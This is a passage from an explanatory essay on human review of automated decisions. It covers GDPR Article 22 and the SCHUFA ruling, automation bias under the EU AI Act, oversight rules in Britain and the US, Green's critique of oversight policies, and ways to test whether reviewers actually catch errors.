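The wording of Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed. Under its draft, automating a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. The member states agreed their position on the wider package of data rules on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament will begin once its members have agreed their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. In November 2026 the law firm Lewis Silkin still described the GDPR changes as a proposal in *Digital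 Rulebook* (2026). The existing Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment apply until the negotiators agree on a new text and it takes effect.

### Automation bias in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets out what people need in order to oversee a system, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR limits decisions made without people. The Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI in products that already need safety checks and AI for sensitive uses such as education, credit scoring and criminal justice. The Commission estimated that 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the EU market would be high-risk.

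The duties fall on the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, such as a hospital or bank, which uses it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) compares these duties with what psychologists know about the causes of automation bias.

| | Duty | Causes of automation bias it can control |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Article 14: design the system so that people can oversee it effectively and stay aware of automation bias | The interface, the information on it and the instructions |
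| Deployer | Article 26: choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Workload, working conditions, training and selection of staff |

The Act mentions automation bias only in the provider's duty, although the bias occurs among the deployer's staff. A provider can write a clear warning but cannot stop a hospital from giving one doctor forty patients. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should also have to make their staff aware of the bias, since deployers control many of its causes. This reading is plausible, but Article 26 does not state such a duty.

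They also warn that providers may treat the duty as met once they have told users that the bias exists. They think the Act requires more, because Article 14 calls for effective oversight. The trial of flawed ChatGPT recommendations supports their concern, since wrong advice lowered doctors' scores even though the doctors had been trained to use AI.

Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and Laux and Ruschemeier found no explanation for this in its legislative history. The Act does not mention algorithm aversion, so a provider could try to comply by making users doubt every output. Suppose a system is right in 95 of 100 cases, and a prominent warning makes staff catch one more error but reject three more correct recommendations. They then make two more mistakes overall, and the deployer and the people it decides about bear the consequences. Lawmakers might accept extra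 mistakes in order to keep people in control, but the Act gives no estimate of how many there would be.

Enforcing the duty would be difficult because awareness is a state of mind, and a single bad decision does not show that automation bias caused it. Re-running a review process as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what staff had been told and check from time stamps how long they spent on each case.

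Courts may also be unable to tell whether the reviewer made a mistake. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from other researchers, a hiring system's provider promises that each group's selection rate will be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men for interview, so the women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, below the promised minimum. A recruiter who accepts the list has ignored this warning sign. But one more woman on the list would have made the rates equal, and EU discrimination law depends more on context than on a fixed ratio. It may therefore be unclear whether the list was unfair, and so whether the recruiter relied on it too much.

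Some decision-support systems may escape these duties. A provider can declare that a system on the list of sensitive uses is not high-risk because, for example, it is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that such a system can still cause automation bias, and no authority checks the declaration before the system goes on sale. However, a listed system always counts as high-risk if it profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates their characteristics or behaviour.

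An organisation can also comply with the AI Act and still breach Article 22. A bank might buy a well-designed system and train its staff about automation bias, yet refuse nearly everyone with a low score. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that these refusals could count as automated decisions under the SCHUFA test. They also doubt that SCHUFA's own system is "AI" as the Act defines it, so Article 22 may apply where the Act does not.

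The high-risk duties do not yet apply. The EU postponed them in the AI part of the same package, which it adopted on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the list of sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. It will therefore be some time before anyone can say how regulators enforce Article 14 or whether it changes how people review.

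### Britain and the United States

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU and then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new rules, a decision is solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". One factor in judging this is how far the decision depends on profiling. Organisations may automate significant decisions more freely than in the EU, provided they inform the people affected and enable them to respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The Act keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, and these would include a hospital's decision to admit a patient.

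The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22, and the FDA's test for exempt medical software covers only one field. Spatola notes that Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are developing rules for government AI that include system inventories, impact assessments and human review. He objects that such policies tend to require that a person can technically intervene, when they should require that the person is in a position to examine the output properly.

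California has gone further in defining involvement. Under the state privacy agency's rules, a person counts as involved in a decision only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Existing systems must follow these rules from January 2027. In September 2026 the state also banned employers from firing people on the decision of AI alone. The effect of such a ban depends on what "alone" means, because an employer could have a manager approve each dismissal and still follow the software every time.

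Colorado's AI Act of 2024, as first passed, gave people the right to appeal harmful decisions in areas such as jobs and loans, with human review if technically feasible. In 2025, before anyone could use that right, lawmakers postponed the law's start.

Under the tests used in Britain and California, a reviewer's signature is not enough. But the tests concern what the reviewer knows, does and is allowed to do, so an organisation could pass them without measuring how many errors its reviewers catch.

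### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studied risk scores in the laboratory with Yiling Chen, made the best-known argument against such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some stressed that officials could override the system, and some required human involvement to be meaningful. Green argued that all of them rely on oversight that, according to the evidence, people mostly cannot provide. People do not reliably judge the quality of an algorithm's advice, and their overrides are often wrong.

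He also argued that the rules do harm. If officials can promise that a person will check every output, they can adopt a system that would otherwise be too inaccurate or unfair to defend. The public believes it is protected, and nobody has to fix the system or explain why the government needs it.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court reasoned much as Green describes. The defendant objected that a judge had used a secret risk score in sentencing him. The court allowed such scores as long as they did not determine the sentence and came with written warnings about their limits. It accepted the score partly because the judge had discretion, although it had no evidence that judges could tell which scores were wrong.

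Green's claim about human ability is too strong if it means that people never improve on a system, because people identifying birds did, and so did some of the judges in Angelova's study. But these results support his criticism of the rules, since few of them require anyone to check whether a particular group of reviewers can improve on the system.

His claim about harm is harder to test, since it depends on what governments would have done without the promise of review. Some would have dropped the system, while others might have used it without review. The EDPS shares his concern, warning that relying on people as the last safeguard can legitimise defective systems. It says systems that violate fundamental rights should be banned outright. Reviewers also cannot fix a score that predicts the wrong thing. If a hospital's model predicts cost instead of illness, a nurse who checks each patient's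 score against the records may find every calculation correct.

### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the human operator takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and its makers.

One case in the EDPS guide fits this description. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been watching a television programme on her phone. Investigators criticised her, but also found that Uber had not done enough to make sure its drivers were paying attention. Prosecutors charged the driver and not the company. She had failed at her job, but people are known to be bad at watching a machine that almost never needs help.

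Even a good reviewer will make many mistakes if she sees enough cases. Suppose she checks 200 decisions a day, 1 per cent are wrong and she catches four-fifths of the errors. She misses an average of 0.4 a day, or 88 in a working year of 220 days. Her name is on all 88, and each may look obvious to someone who examines it later with more time. Disciplining her for one of them does not help her manager understand why the system produced about 440 errors that year.

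Fear of blame can also make review worse. The EDPS notes that staff may hesitate to override a recommendation in case it later proves right, and the malpractice survey suggests that doctors have some reason for this fear. But accountability reduced students' errors in the simulated flight task, perhaps because they could do something about those errors. A reviewer with twenty seconds per case often cannot. When someone misses an alarm, the EDPS recommends that the organisation ask how many alarms the person was handling and whether the procedures were adequate before asking why the person missed it.

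### Four conditions for effective oversight

The EDPS bases its advice on four conditions from a 2024 paper by Sarah Sterz and colleagues. Reviewers need a way to intervene, enough information to evaluate the output, the freedom to override it when appropriate, and intentions that fit the role. The guide illustrates how each condition can be missing even when a reviewer is formally in place.

Polish job centres used software from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could change the result, but in practice they had much less freedom to do so. They had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to make changes, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

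Giving reviewers information does not always help them. In a 2021 experiment described in the guide, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients with the help of a machine-learning system. Their choices became less accurate when the system gave wrong recommendations with easily understood explanations.

The condition about intentions is the least familiar. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, some of whom received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias and others from one that wasn't. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put the company's interests before fairness. A reviewer who wants to please her employer will not correct a bias that suits it. In the Robodebt scheme, staff who were supposed to check debt notices had targets that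 rewarded them for issuing more, and many passed the notices on without proper review.

Good review requires these four conditions, but the evidence suggests they are not enough. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment could choose any category, could see the image, were free to disagree and presumably wanted to be right. Wrong suggestions still misled many of them. The participants in the heart-sound trial were in much the same position. A hospital that meets all four conditions has removed some common reasons for failure, but it still has to measure whether its doctors catch errors.

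The EDPS defines effective oversight as involvement that has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. By that definition, an organisation chart or a training record can't show that review is effective. The guide calls for standard ways of measuring performance. Without them, the four conditions can only help identify bad arrangements.

### Contesting a decision and answering for it

There are reasons besides accuracy to involve a person. OQ said that some of SCHUFA's data about her was wrong. A clerk who routinely approves the bank's refusals sees the same data as the software and has no reason to doubt it, but OQ knows her own history and has a strong incentive to check. Her right under Article 22 to contest an automated decision is therefore valuable even if the clerk is not good at spotting errors.

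This kind of review can be much easier than checking every refusal. Suppose a bank's software refuses 200 applicants, 20 of them because of wrong data. A clerk who reads all 200 files will find nothing wrong with nine out of ten and will soon start to skim. Suppose instead that the clerk reads only the files of the 30 applicants who ask for a review, and 15 of them have evidence of a mistake, such as proof that they repaid a debt. Half of the files then contain an error, which the applicant has already found. The Harris County defendant who had been in custody elsewhere also supplied a missing fact.

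Five people in this example never complain. They may not know the data were wrong or may not have time to appeal, and they are likely to include people with little money or education. An appeal also puts the work of correcting errors on the person harmed by them. Appeals are a reasonable way to find mistakes that only the person affected could know about, but they don't justify leaving known faults in the system.

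Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, objects that research on oversight usually focuses on the professional who uses the system. Ji's central question is whether the person subject to the decision can still understand, question and reshape it. Even a right to have a decision reversed, Ji adds, usually does not let people challenge its goal. A rejected loan applicant might learn that she would have been approved with a higher income, but she cannot dispute the bank's view of what makes someone creditworthy. The argument is philosophical and offers no new data, but the limit it describes is real. Disputes about the criteria themselves have to be settled by a regulator, a court or a vote.

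Review also gives people someone who must answer for what happened to them. The old man's doctor can tell his family what she saw when she examined him and why she thought he should stay. They are entitled to that explanation even if a program would have made the same choice. But she can answer only for what she controls, so if the hospital chose a threshold of 20 per cent to protect itself from complaints, someone who took part in that choice should have to defend it.

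This is a good defence of review, but it justifies less than many laws require. It supports a right of appeal to a person with real authority, and a named official who is accountable for the system. It does not justify making an employee approve hundreds of outputs a day, since nobody affected can speak to her and she has no time to form her own reasons.

### Proving that review works before relying on it

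Green instead proposes shifting attention from the reviewer to the institution. An agency that wants to use an algorithm would first have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that the planned human oversight works, and would then need public approval. Under most current rules, the agency can appoint a reviewer and assume that the reviewer will provide oversight.

The mammogram experiment and the Dane County trial show that such tests are feasible. It is less clear that a legal duty to run them would improve decisions. Agencies could choose easy cases, or test alert volunteers and then give the job to tired staff. Spatola recommends testing whether people can still detect failures after repeated exposure to a system, which a first-day test would not show.

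The number of planted errors matters as well. If reviewers catch all of 20 planted errors, their true miss rate could still be as high as 14 per cent. This follows from asking how high the miss rate, m, could be before a perfect result became very unlikely:

(1 − m)²⁰ = 0.05, so m ≈ 0.14.

With 60 planted errors and no misses, the limit falls to about 5 per cent. A hospital could reach 60 by pooling the results of many doctors, but this would measure their performance as a group, and the hospital could overlook one doctor who misses many errors.

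### Checking reviewers at work

Airports continue such tests during normal work. Threat Image Projection inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, then immediately tells the screener whether she found or missed them. The EDPS presents it as a way to keep people alert when real threats are rare, but gives no results. The guide does cite research in which people who experienced a system's failures during training showed less automation bias afterwards.

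Planting errors to test reviewers would be harder in hospitals and courts than in airports. A screener loses a few seconds on a fictional weapon, but a wrong recommendation planted in a real patient's record could harm the patient. Past cases with altered recommendations are safer, but staff may recognise them as tests. Planted errors also have to resemble the system's real errors, and the most dangerous of these may be ones nobody has thought of.

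An office can check a sample of past decisions without planting anything. Suppose a benefits office makes 10,000 automated decisions a month and 100 of them are wrong. If it checks a random 2 per cent, it will find two errors a month on average. Over a year this gives a rough estimate of the error rate, but it corrects almost none of the mistakes. The EDPS therefore recommends checking more of the risky or uncertain cases, and including in the sample every group the system might treat badly. Sampling works for deciding whether the system needs repair, provided the office is willing to switch it off.

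Adding a second reviewer is another common remedy. If each reviewer misses 30 per cent of errors independently, only 9 per cent will get past both, but the figure stays at 30 per cent if both trust the same recommendation and miss the same errors. The EDPS mentions having the two work separately, which should help to keep their mistakes independent. It also cites a laboratory study by Schikora on the "four-eyes principle", but that study is poor support for using a second reviewer because it was about bribery and found more corruption when two people had to decide together.

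Better evidence supports keeping records of overrides. Angelova and colleagues used such records to tell successful judges from unsuccessful ones, and researchers in Virginia used them to reveal racial differences in sentencing. A hospital that keeps these records also has to track patients' outcomes, and it must not set a target for overrides. If managers treat every override as a problem, as some did in Poland, staff will stop overriding and the records will become useless.

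Organisations may not want to discover that their reviewers are failing. The EDPS therefore recommends regular outside audits and describes a proposal by Laux to build distrust into oversight. The proposal would require organisations to justify their systems publicly, limit overseers' terms, have several people share decisions, and let those affected go to court. The EDPS says the proposal may not work where an organisation's own norms are biased. Laux calls it a scaffolding for local arrangements and does not claim that it would remove the risk.

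Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that oversight also depends on relationships among professionals, developers and the people they affect. A doctor who sees a high-confidence score may stop asking colleagues for a second opinion, which removes a check that no rule required. Banks draws on studies of how experts work in fields such as radiology and policing, but the effect on error rates is still a hypothesis. Hospitals could examine it cheaply by counting how often doctors consult each other before and after a system is introduced.

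### Information for the person decided about

These checks don't help a person find out what happened in her own case, but the GDPR entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The CJEU clarified this right in February 2025, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that people must receive an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. After this ruling, SCHUFA's answer to OQ would be harder to defend.

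The AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of the role certain high-risk systems played in a decision. In its guide, the EDPS also recommends giving people simple ways to report errors and telling them what changed as a result. These measures could give reviewers facts they would otherwise lack, but the guide includes no figures on how many errors the measures uncover.

They also work only for people who know that a system was involved. If the man in the emergency department knew, he could ask why a risk of 35 per cent was enough for "admit", and mention that his daughter is a nurse and will be staying with him. If the doctor just tells him that he needs to stay, he will have no reason to ask about the threshold.
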